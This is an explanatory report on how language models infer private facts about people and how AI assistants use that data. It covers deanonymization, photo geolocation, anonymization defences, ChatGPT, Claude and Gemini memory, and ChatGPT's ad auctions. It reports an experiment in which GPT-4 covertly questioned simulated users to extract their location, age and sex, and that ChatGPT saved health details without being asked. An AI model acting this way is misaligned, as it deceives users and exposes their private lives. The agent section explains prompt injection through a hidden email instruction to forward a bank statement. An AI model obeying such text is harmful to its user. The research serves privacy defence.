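Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of volunteers who had shared both their Facebook likes and the personal details their model was to predict. They used this data to find patterns, such as a link between liking curly fries and high intelligence. An attacker using a language model only has to write the instructions, because the model has already learned from its general training to associate hook turns with Melbourne.

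Kosinski's model worked only with Facebook likes, but a language model can use almost any writing, including public posts, leaked emails and a colleague's messages. In 2013 an advertiser would have needed a data set and a statistician to profile a stranger, whereas a jealous former partner can now do it with a chatbot subscription. Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that the models rarely refused such requests. Google's models refused 10.7% of them, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none.

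A chatbot can also draw out personal facts through conversation. Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to be a pleasant conversational partner while secretly trying to find out each user's location, age and sex. Another copy played the users and was told not to reveal these facts. The first copy still got 59.2% of them right. Real people might be more careful than the simulated users, or much less careful.

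An attacker who has inferred a person's attributes can try to use them to find the person's name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

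These users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. In a more realistic test, the agent had transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, from which the publisher had removed some personal details. It identified nine of the scientists, as far as the researchers could verify. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but that the cost of doing so has fallen. This matters because most people who write under a false name have relied on not being worth an investigator's time.

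### Locating photographs

In mid-April 2025, asking ChatGPT where a photograph was taken became popular on social media. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes people uploading pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners to OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models, which often named the place quickly and correctly. People tend to share successes, so the trend could not show how often the models were right.

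A photograph can reveal more than where it was taken. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the Reddit experiment to ordinary pictures posted online, using human labels for each owner's personal attributes. Most later measurements concern location, where the correct answer is a pair of coordinates rather than an annotator's guess.

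Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Their method has a model list clues such as plants, buildings and road markings, then narrow the location from a region to a point using web searches. Broad features such as climate and terrain mostly identified the region, while finding the right neighbourhood usually depended on a small, distinctive detail.

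In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October and November 2026 with a much simpler prompt that asked only for coordinates.

| Model | Photographs | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 525 ordinary scenes | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 525 ordinary scenes | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 4,536 from Flickr | 24.3% | 41.0% |
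| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4,536 from Flickr | 17.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 5,000 street views | 7.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 5,000 street views | 6.1% | 11.7% |

The newer models do not look better here, but they had different pictures and less elaborate instructions, so the table can't show whether models are improving. Street views are harder because many show only a road and some trees. Even so, Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66.4% of them. It placed 7.0% within a kilometre, but that figure is probably too high, since Jiang and colleagues found that 274 of the 5,000 images (5.5%) had printed coordinates that a model could read.

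A guess within a kilometre does not identify an address. Location History's typical error was 20 metres, fifty times smaller. Gemini-3.8-Flash came within 100 metres for 7.5% of the Flickr pictures and within 10 metres for 0.55%. The low rate within 10 metres is weak evidence that the model had not memorised the coordinates of these pictures, which have been public for years. But knowing the neighbourhood may be enough for a stalker who already knows what the person looks like, and Shi and colleagues' method cost only 12 to 17 cents per picture.

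Jiang and colleagues also found that the usual tests had understated the danger of general models relative to specialised software, which often works by finding similar pictures in a large database. Three quarters of the Flickr test pictures came from photographers who had other pictures in the database, so a system could find the place by matching the photographer's camera and habits. One such system, GeoRanker, placed 32.7% of the pictures within a kilometre. That share fell to 12.1% when the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from its database, compared with 25.1% when they instead removed the same number of mostly random pictures. The general models use no database, so their scores did not change, and Gemini-3.8-Flash moved from third place to first.

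### How much research there is

Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the risk they addressed. Only 5.8% dealt with attribute inference, including working out where a photograph was taken, and defences against such inference. Another 48.4% dealt with models leaking their training data, and 43.6% with keeping users' data from the company that runs the model or from anyone who breaks into it.

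The period began long before language models could profile people from a few comments, which partly explains the low share. The researchers sorted the papers with GPT-4.1 and checked its sorting on 50 of them, of which only about three would have been on attribute inference if the sample was typical. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is far too large to be a sorting error. The imbalance matters because the methods in the larger groups of papers, such as differential privacy, mostly do not stop a model from inferring things about people.

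### Removing names and rewriting text

The oldest defence is to remove names, places, dates and other identifying words automatically. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced such words with asterisks. The tool can delete "Melbourne" but miss indirect clues to the city, such as "hook turn". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across all the attributes tested, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for facts that a reader could pick up directly from the text, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% for those that needed some reasoning.

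Deleting whole posts might work better if people knew which ones to delete. Khan and colleagues' program traces each guess back to particular posts. For the Reddit users, it typically cited about 3% of a person's history, or about 14 comments for someone with the average of 450. Removing these reduced the program's success much more than removing the same number at random. Few people could find these posts unaided, since Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, found that Americans foresaw such inferences only slightly better than chance. Even deleting the cited posts doesn't guarantee privacy, because they were enough on their own to recover the fact in only 51.9% of cases, so other posts often held useful clues too.

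A language model can instead rewrite the text to remove the clues while keeping the message. "I always get stuck waiting for a hook turn" might become "I always get stuck waiting to turn". *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on SynthPAI and scored how much of the meaning and readability each preserved, with the original text set at 100.

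| Defence | Accuracy of inference | Meaning | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 100 | 100 |
| Masking names and other details | 49.9% | 73 | 29 |
| Paraphrasing | 57.9% | 85 | 83 |
| Rewriting against a model that tries to guess | 33.4% | 85 | 99 |
| RUPTA, which also checks usefulness | 47.4% | 92 | 86 |
| IntentAnony, which keeps what the writer meant to convey | 41.0% | 98 | 95 |

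Masking performed badly on every measure. It replaced much of the text with asterisks, yet a model could still infer half the facts. Ordinary paraphrasing barely helped, because it changes the words but keeps the clues. The strongest protection came from repeatedly having one model infer personal facts and another remove the clues it had used, but this lost about a seventh of the meaning. IntentAnony, Shen and colleagues' own method, first infers why the person is writing and then keeps the details that serve that purpose. A woman asking for advice about her pregnancy can't hide her sex without making the question useless, so it is reasonable to accept somewhat weaker protection to keep such details.

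Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the attribute. The strongest rewriting method reduced correct guesses of location from 33% to zero, but correct guesses of sex only from 94% to 76%. A model with no clues to a person's city must choose from thousands, but for sex it has two main options, and small habits of style may still point to one of them.

Yan and colleagues tried to stop the model from answering at all. Their program adds a string of characters to the end of a post and changes the string at random, up to 10,000 times, keeping the changes that make a model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This cut accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7% on a small version of Llama 2. The post's original text stayed the same, and the measured similarity to the original was 98%. If an attacker guessed at random whenever the model refused, about 14% would still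 be right.

Adding a string of odd characters to the end of a text changes its meaning less than the other defences do, but it is probably the least dependable defence. The program that tunes the string needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not tune one for GPT-4o or Gemini. A string tuned on several Llama models worked on two closely related models, but an attacker can use another kind of model or delete the string. The researchers' separate rewriting method works on any model. It reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to 28.4% and scored 87 out of 100 for usefulness.

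For photographs, Shi and colleagues' defence replaces small clues with ones that suggest a distant place with similar scenery. The share of pictures that Gemini-3-Flash could place within a kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and GPT-5-mini's share fell from 17.0% to 2.5%. An attacker who asked for several possible locations, or told the model to ignore clues that conflicted, recovered some of the lost accuracy. The edited pictures looked much like the originals, but they contained false details, which may not matter in a holiday snap but would in a picture meant as evidence of a broken pavement or a car accident.

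## How AI assistants remember their users and read their accounts

The models in those tests had to infer personal facts from writing meant for other readers. People tell an assistant such as ChatGPT many of the same facts directly, because they want help with a job application, a rash or a holiday. An assistant's memory consists of the notes or past chats it keeps and uses in later conversations. The resulting profile is mostly in plain sentences, unlike a recommender's embedding.

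### From a message to a later answer

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works only from its context, which is the text it receives with each request. To give it a memory, the company stores text about the user and adds some of it to the context of later conversations.

The stored text can be saved notes or past chats. Saved notes are short sentences about the user, kept separately from the chats they came from. The software can also search past chats for anything relevant to the new question, which requires no notes. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of somebody who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

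OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of how ChatGPT's memory has developed, uses a trip to Singapore as an example. With saved notes, the trip might go through these steps:

1. In spring, the user types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July".
2. The model calls a small program, labelled "bio" in the data that ChatGPT users can download, which stores a sentence such as "User is travelling to Singapore in July".
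3. Weeks later, the user starts a new chat and asks what to pack for a work trip. The software puts the note into the context along with the question.
4. The model recommends light clothes and an umbrella.

Retrieval skips the second step, and in the third step the software has to find the original chat. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, shows these searches as they happen and links to the chats it used, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

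Saved notes go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is back home in California from a trip to Singapore, asks for a takeaway that is still open, and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. The company launched saved notes in April 2024 and a year later added "dreaming", a background process that reads many past chats and writes a summary of the user. The June 2026 version keeps updating the summary, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

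Memory also carries facts between subjects that people might prefer to keep apart. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella gives the example of a note that someone has depression and takes Lexapro, an antidepressant. That note can affect answers about health months later, and a detail from a chat about dinner can resurface in one about work or money. Garimella also points out that anyone who wanted a quick picture of a person's life would choose the memory file over the full set of chats.

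### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined real memory files with the help of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that entitles people to a copy of their data. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, in conversations containing 22,971 messages, or about one for every 11 messages.

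The researchers searched the user's message before each save for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" to find out who had started it. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had made the other 96% of saves without one. The search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion.

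GPT-4o then labelled the contents using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the memories and special-category data, which covers health, religion, sexuality, politics and similar matters, in 7%. ChatGPT had saved personal data about 91% of the 65 people, special-category data about 54% and health information about 35%.

GPT-4o's labels for personal data are not very reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The true share of memories containing personal data could therefore be well above or below 28%.

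GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories, a judgement on which it agreed with the researchers 93% of the time. Some of these memories are intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Another example in the paper is a user's description of their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. But 73% of the psychological memories recorded a desire, which included any preference or goal, so a note that somebody likes short emails could count. The 52% is therefore a poor measure of how many secrets ChatGPT had stored, but better evidence that the notes record what people want and plan, which Kosinski's model could only have guessed from their likes.

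### How accurate the memories were

On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's earlier messages or memories. According to the abstract, however, 84% of the memories were "directly grounded in user context". Someone who has written thousands of words to ChatGPT will have used most common words at some point, and a false sentence can consist entirely of words the user once typed. The overlap fell to 47% when the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it.

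Their other test is more informative. They asked GPT-4o whether each memory followed from what the user had said.

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

About three quarters of the memories were things people had disclosed, and most of the rest were inferences. The researchers' ratings of a sample of 50 memories agreed with GPT-4o's about 94% of the time. Some of the "unsupported" memories were probably correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen.

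The mistakes are easy to understand. One person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", a sensible guess, though the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. Another asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a character in a story, and ChatGPT recorded that the person had become creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. Someone reading the file later could not easily tell that this person was fictional.

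### Rewriting questions before sending them

Dash and colleagues also built a tool called Attribution Shield, which warns users about what ChatGPT might save and suggests a less personal version of their question. For example, it would replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The second version asks for the same help without stating that the user smokes.

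The researchers built two versions of the tool from open language models. They trained one on about 87 examples from five users and put ten examples in the other's instructions. They tested both on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. When they had GPT-4o pick which question in each pair revealed less about the user, it chose the rewritten one 94.4% of the time for the trained version and every time for the other. They also compared ChatGPT's answers to the original and rewritten questions, and judged the answers to the rewritten ones just as useful in 87% of cases for the trained version and 91% for the other.

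This test is easy to pass because a rewrite need only be slightly less personal than the original question. The researchers did not measure how often ChatGPT would still have saved something. OpenAI also receives the rewritten question from the same account, and a person who asks three times about quitting cannabis reveals a good deal even without writing "I". Reporters identified Thelma Arnold from her AOL searches in much the same way.

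The models that do the rewriting have between 20 and 32 billion parameters, which would take up about 10 to 16 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than most phones have available. The researchers ran them on their institute's servers. Anyone who used the tool that way would hide the original question from the assistant's provider but send it to the organisation running the servers.

### Health information in ChatGPT's memory

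Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked specifically for health information in a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved 7,051 memory updates on 766 of these people. Zaman and Hoque searched in several languages for requests to save information, allowing for misspellings, and concluded that ChatGPT had saved 95% of the updates without being asked. This is close to Dash's 96%, so the English trigger words probably did not distort the earlier result much.

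They report that 21% of conversations and 41% of memory updates contained personal health information. The 41% is doubtful. Llama 3.3, the model that did the labelling, also scored each update's risk from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that it contained no personal health data or was purely general. Of the 7,051 updates, 5,760 (82%) scored 1, so at least 1,608 must have been labelled as health information despite that score. If the scores are right, the true share is closer to 18%. Most of the updates labelled as health information (62%) were in a category for details such as age, sex and occupation given as background to a medical question.

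About 3.6% of the conversations Zaman and Hoque studied had a high or extreme risk score, and so did about 3.6% of the memory updates. These counts do not show that memory retains the riskiest disclosures disproportionately, as they argue. Their examples support the claim better, although they altered the details to protect the users. One memory records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The saved note remains until someone deletes or revises it, though a cough usually lasts a few weeks.

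Saving details unprompted does not contradict OpenAI's policy. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company said that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself". But OpenAI's page on the memory settings describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", which is untrue of about 95% of the memories in both studies.

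The clearest conflict is over sensitive information. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of about a third of their users. Zaman and Hoque counted 135 memory updates about stigmatised conditions, a category covering mental and reproductive health, HIV and drug use. ChatGPT saved nearly all of these memories without being asked, unless users were far more likely than usual to request them. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

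Both studies examined the older system of separate notes. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed users a summary by default, and Zaman and Hoque report that the downloadable data no longer included memory entries. OpenAI says the summary may leave out things ChatGPT remembers. Outside researchers would therefore struggle to repeat either study. Users can still switch back to the old list. ChatGPT now sometimes shows the sources of a personalised answer below it, though OpenAI says these may also be incomplete.

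Anthropic's default is stricter. Claude also saves memories unprompted, but it leaves out topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns on a setting for them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. With the setting on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. This is an advantage because users can correct a bad note while they still remember what prompted it. Claude never stores certain facts, such as government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. Claude may not always recognise a sensitive topic, however, and ChatGPT's record is a good reason to want an outside test.

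### Google's Personal Intelligence

An assistant's memory depends on what people tell it. Users can also let it read connected apps, such as their email, photos or calendar, which contain many things they would never think to mention. Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that does this, for its Gemini assistant in January 2026. At first only American subscribers on plans costing $19.99 or $249.99 a month could use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026). In March, Google began extending it to free users in the United States, in the Gemini app, the Chrome browser and AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine.

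Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) lists Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward, the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, describes using the feature while buying tyres for a family minivan. Gemini found the tyre size and suggested an all-weather set because Google Photos contained pictures of road trips to Oklahoma. It then read the licence plate number from another photograph and used Gmail to identify which version of the van the family owned.

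The Gemini 3 models that Google used at launch could take in about a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. Many people's emails and photographs come to far more than that, so the model cannot read everything each time. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper, describes a solution called "context packing", which puts only selected pieces of the user's data into the model's context. When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the hotel booking and the flight, then looks for past restaurant reservations that show what the person likes. It can add details from photographs, earlier chats, searches and YouTube history.

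In 2010 Google kept Ari Brand's emails, searches and household budget in "separate pots". Personal Intelligence combines such data when a question requires it, which brings Google much closer to Schmidt's "we know" than it was when he said it. It could also predict a person's first visit to Lisbon, which their past movements would not reveal, from the dates and address in a hotel confirmation.

Woodward argues that the design protects privacy because the data "already lives at Google", so users do not have to send it to anyone else. No new company receives the emails, but the design weakens some of the protection that scattered data gave people against anyone who got into their account. An ex-partner using someone's unlocked laptop used to need time and some idea of what to search for, but can now ask Gemini a single question.

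Woodward writes that Gemini does not train "directly" on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but on limited information such as prompts and responses, after Google has taken steps to filter or obscure personal data. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) repeats the first part almost word for word. Venkatachary's list of training data is longer and includes "summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer your prompts". Excerpts can contain text from the inbox itself, so if Gemini quotes a sentence from a doctor's message to answer a question, some version of that sentence could become training data. Google does not say how well its filters work.

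The limit on sensitive topics also covers only what Gemini brings up unprompted. Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about matters such as health, which could spare someone an unwelcome remark about a diagnosis in front of a colleague. But it will discuss these matters if the user asks, so it must still be able to find the relevant emails.

### Golf and other wrong inferences

Woodward's example of a wrong inference is a parent with hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course. Gemini might infer that the parent loves golf, when they love their son, who plays it. The photographs and location are accurate, but the inferred reason for being there is wrong. The reason for a recorded visit to a clinic can be misinterpreted in the same way.

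Venkatachary lists several more:

- A receipt for heavy metal tickets leads to concert suggestions, but the tickets were a present for a brother.
- Gemini recommends the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.
- It suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left.
- A user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini proposes a steakhouse.

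The last of these is the most worrying, because Google's remedy for all the others is for users to correct Gemini. The paper acknowledges that the software sometimes misses such corrections, but gives no figures for how often any of these errors occur. *The Personalization Mirage* measured a high rate of over-inference when models had only a few facts. An inbox gives a model many more facts, but also more material that could mislead it about the user, such as receipts for presents bought for other people.

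### Moving memories between assistants

An assistant with years of notes about a user is hard to replace, so companies have made it easier for their rivals' users to bring those notes with them. Google announced its version in March 2026 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). The user pastes a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, then copies the resulting summary of their preferences, relationships and personal history into Gemini. Anthropic offers a similar prompt for people moving to Claude.

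Google's users can also upload their entire chat history. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download it from ChatGPT or Claude as a compressed file, and gives the upload limit as five files a day of up to five gigabytes each. Neither kind of import was available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

These tools make Schmidt's old argument about competition more convincing, because moving a memory file takes only a few minutes. But importing copies the file, so the person has a profile at two companies until they delete the first. The copy may also include the first assistant's mistakes without the conversations that would explain them, so a mistaken note such as "User likes Nirvana" could look to Google like something the user had said.

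Google saves imported chats in the user's account activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models. Someone who turned off training in ChatGPT should therefore check Google's settings before importing their conversations.

### Agents that carry out tasks

Personal Intelligence mostly responds to users' questions. Venkatachary describes it as the technical foundation for agents, assistants that carry out tasks by themselves. Claude Cowork, a product for handing tasks to Claude, already shares its memory with Claude's ordinary chats. In Anthropic's example, somebody plans a conference in a chat and then has Cowork prepare the budget. The number of people, the city and the speakers are already in Cowork's memory.

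In that example the user still assigns the task. A user could also let an agent start by itself, for instance by booking another flight when the airline emails that the original is cancelled. The agent would have to keep reading the inbox and have permission to spend the user's money.

In 2010, Schmidt expected computers to become people's assistants decades later, but much of that happened within 16 years. He also thought people wanted Google to tell them what they should be doing next. An agent can do it for them, so its wrong inferences can do more harm. If Gemini wrongly concludes that a parent loves golf, it may make a useless suggestion, but an agent with a payment card could book a course of lessons.

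Agents also create a new way for private information to leak. An agent that reads email takes in text written by strangers, and one of them could include an instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's message as text in the same context, and may fail to distinguish them. An agent that can send email could then forward the statement, whereas an assistant that can only answer questions would at worst give its user a strange reply.

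Google says it has made Personal Intelligence more resistant to prompt injection, but does not say by how much. A company can also make its agent ask for approval before sending or buying anything. This is probably the most dependable protection, but each request takes away some of the convenience of having an agent that acts on its own.

### What the privacy controls protect against

Temporary chats mainly prevent a conversation from affecting later ones. In ChatGPT, they do not create or update memories, but they can still draw on existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat that ChatGPT may use for memory. For safety, ChatGPT may also use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

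A temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, which is useful for planning a surprise party on a shared tablet, but the company's servers still receive every word. Employers may also be able to read such chats. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, "incognito" chats do not appear in the employee's own history, but Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days and the employer can export them. An employer could therefore read an employee's incognito question to Claude about an illness.

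Deleting a fact can be hard because it may be in several places. Suppose a user told ChatGPT that they had depression and now wants to remove this. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If a connected Gmail account contained an email from a psychiatrist, the user would also have to delete the email or disconnect the account. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete anything.

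OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat also cannot simply undo training that has already used it. In Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation removed it from the summary that Claude kept of the user. In the new system, memories remain after the conversations they came from are deleted, and users have to delete them separately. Someone used to the old system could easily believe that deleting a conversation had also deleted the memories from it.

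On-device processing protects against more, because if the model and the notes stay on the phone, the company never receives the conversation and cannot train on it, lose it to hackers or hand it to a court. Zaman and Hoque recommend this for health questions. They also suggest a compromise in which a small program on the phone replaces names, places and diagnoses with placeholders before sending the question to a larger model elsewhere. The program would miss some clues, as the automatic masking of Reddit comments did. A phone also has room only for a fairly small model, and an agent that books a hotel must still give the hotel a name and dates. Somebody who knows the phone's passcode could still read the notes.

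Sealed cloud processing tries to offer the same privacy with a larger model. Apple has used a version called Private Cloud Compute since 2024, and Google announced one called Private AI Compute in 2025. The designs differ, but the general method is as follows:

1. The server runs the model in a protected environment that is meant to keep out even the company's own administrators.
2. It sends the phone a signed statement identifying the software it is running.
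3. The phone checks the statement against a list of approved software. If it matches, the phone encrypts the question so that only the protected environment can read it.
4. The server returns an encrypted answer and erases the question.

This protects against curious employees, many kinds of break-in, and a company that quietly keeps more data than it promised. It fails if the hardware has a flaw or if the approved software itself stores or leaks the data, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders can inspect that software.

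If a server erases every question, an assistant's notes about the user have to be kept on the phone, or in storage that only the user's devices can decrypt, and sent back to the server with each new question. Connected apps leave a bigger privacy gap. Even if Gemini read a psychiatrist's email inside a perfectly sealed server and then erased it, the original would still be in Gmail, on Google's ordinary servers.

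## How profiles are used to choose advertisements and to persuade

The facts that help an assistant give a better answer can also help a company choose an advertisement. OpenAI, for example, began selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026. Advertisers use profiles mainly to find people who are likely to buy anyway. Advertisers can also use profiles to word an appeal or set a price, but the evidence that this works is more mixed.

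### How an advertising auction works

Large online services usually sell advertising space through automatic auctions, which take a fraction of a second. A typical auction has four steps:

1. The service gathers the ads that are allowed to appear in the space.
2. For each ad, it predicts the probability *p* that this user will click.
3. It multiplies *p* by *b*, the most the advertiser will pay for a click. The result, *b* × *p*, is the ad's score.
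4. The ad with the highest score wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough per click to match the runner-up's score, which is b₂p₂ / p₁.

Suppose a tent shop bids $4 per click and a meal-kit company bids $3. Of every 1,000 users, 200 are planning a camping trip. They click on the tent ad 4% of the time and everyone else clicks on it 0.25% of the time, so the average is 1%. Both groups click on the meal-kit ad 1.5% of the time. The table gives each ad's score multiplied by 1,000, which is what 1,000 views would be worth at the advertiser's full bid.

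| What the service can tell | Tent shop | Meal-kit company | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | $40 | $45 | Meal kits |
| The user is planning to camp | $160 | $45 | Tents |
| The user is not planning to camp | $10 | $45 | Meal kits |

Without a prediction about each user, the meal-kit company wins every time and gets 15 clicks, worth $45 at its bid. If the service can identify the campers, the tent shop gets 8 clicks from them and the meal-kit company gets 12 from the rest. Those 20 clicks are worth $68, so the prediction adds $23 of value to the same 1,000 views.

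The service doesn't necessarily receive that $23. With only two bidders, its income would fall from $40 to $17, because the tent shop would face little competition for campers and the meal-kit company even less for everyone else. If each advertiser had a rival willing to bid as much, the service's income would rise from $45 to $68. A service therefore gains most from better predictions when many advertisers compete for the same kinds of people.

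### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By the end of August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's goal is $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

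OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests starting with a bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also pay for views, or ask the system to look for people who are likely to buy something or sign up. They supply "context hints", descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant. These hints help the system match ads to chats but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular chat.

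EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ads are selected. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then retrieves a shortlist of ads that might fit, much as a recommender system does. A language model also reads the chat and nominates candidates. An auction then decides which ad appears and what it costs. This process runs separately from the model that writes the answer, and OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

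Which data the system uses depends on where the user lives and on two settings, "Personalize ads" and "Past chats and memory". The table is based on OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Data | Personalised ads on | Personalised ads off | European Economic Area and Switzerland at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the current chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
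| Ads the user has clicked on or hidden | Yes | No | No |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless turned off separately | No | No |

In OpenAI's example at the launch, someone looking for recipes may see an ad for meal kits. The system needs only the current chat to choose that ad. With memory switched on, it could also use a note that the person is vegetarian, or a conversation from last week about feeding a family of five.

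Turning off the separate switch for past chats and memory may not keep all of that information from the ad system. When personalised ads are on, the current chat includes ChatGPT's "personalized model responses", which may draw on memory. For example, if ChatGPT has stored a child's nut allergy in memory and suggests a nut-free cake, the ad system could use the word "nut-free" from the current chat, even if the user has barred it from reading the memory directly. Turning off "Personalize ads" altogether is safer.

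Users can also delete their ad data, though OpenAI can keep it for up to 30 days afterwards. They can avoid ads completely by paying for one of the more expensive plans or, on the Free plan, by accepting fewer messages and losing access to some tools, such as image generation. Temporary chats don't show ads either.

OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. This keeps an ad for sleeping pills from appearing under a message about insomnia. But the rule does not by itself stop a conversation about insomnia from influencing which ad appears in a later conversation about mattresses.

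### What advertisers learn

OpenAI promises that advertisers never see users' chats, memories, names or email addresses. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases. The current chat still always helps determine which ads a user sees, and past chats may too. OpenAI does the matching itself, so a shop can reach people who are planning a camping trip without seeing their chats or learning who they are.

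An advertiser can learn a little more about people who click on its ad. Suppose a law firm writes an ad for people who are separating from a spouse and have young children. The firm can put a code in the ad's link that identifies the group of ads it came from, then use the code to guess what a visitor had been discussing with ChatGPT. If the visitor fills in a contact form, the firm can attach that guess to a name. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) forbid advertisers to use advertising data to identify users or infer sensitive information about them. OpenAI can remove a firm for breaking this rule, but it would find it hard to detect what a firm does with the data on its own computers.

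Advertisers can also send information back to OpenAI about what people do after they engage with an ad, either through a small piece of OpenAI's code on their websites or in reports from their own servers. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives purchases and sign-ups as examples and says that these signals help the company show more relevant ads. A user who buys a tent after clicking on an ad may therefore reveal the purchase to OpenAI without mentioning it in a chat. According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, OpenAI changed its American privacy policy on 30 April to disclose that it receives such purchase data.

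### Customer lists

In mid-2026 OpenAI also began letting advertisers upload lists of their customers. An observer noticed the feature in May, and more advertisers got it in July. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the lists can contain email addresses, phone numbers or advertising identifiers from Android phones, and OpenAI looks for users who match. The advertiser can then show ads only to those users, hide ads from them, or bid more or less to reach them.

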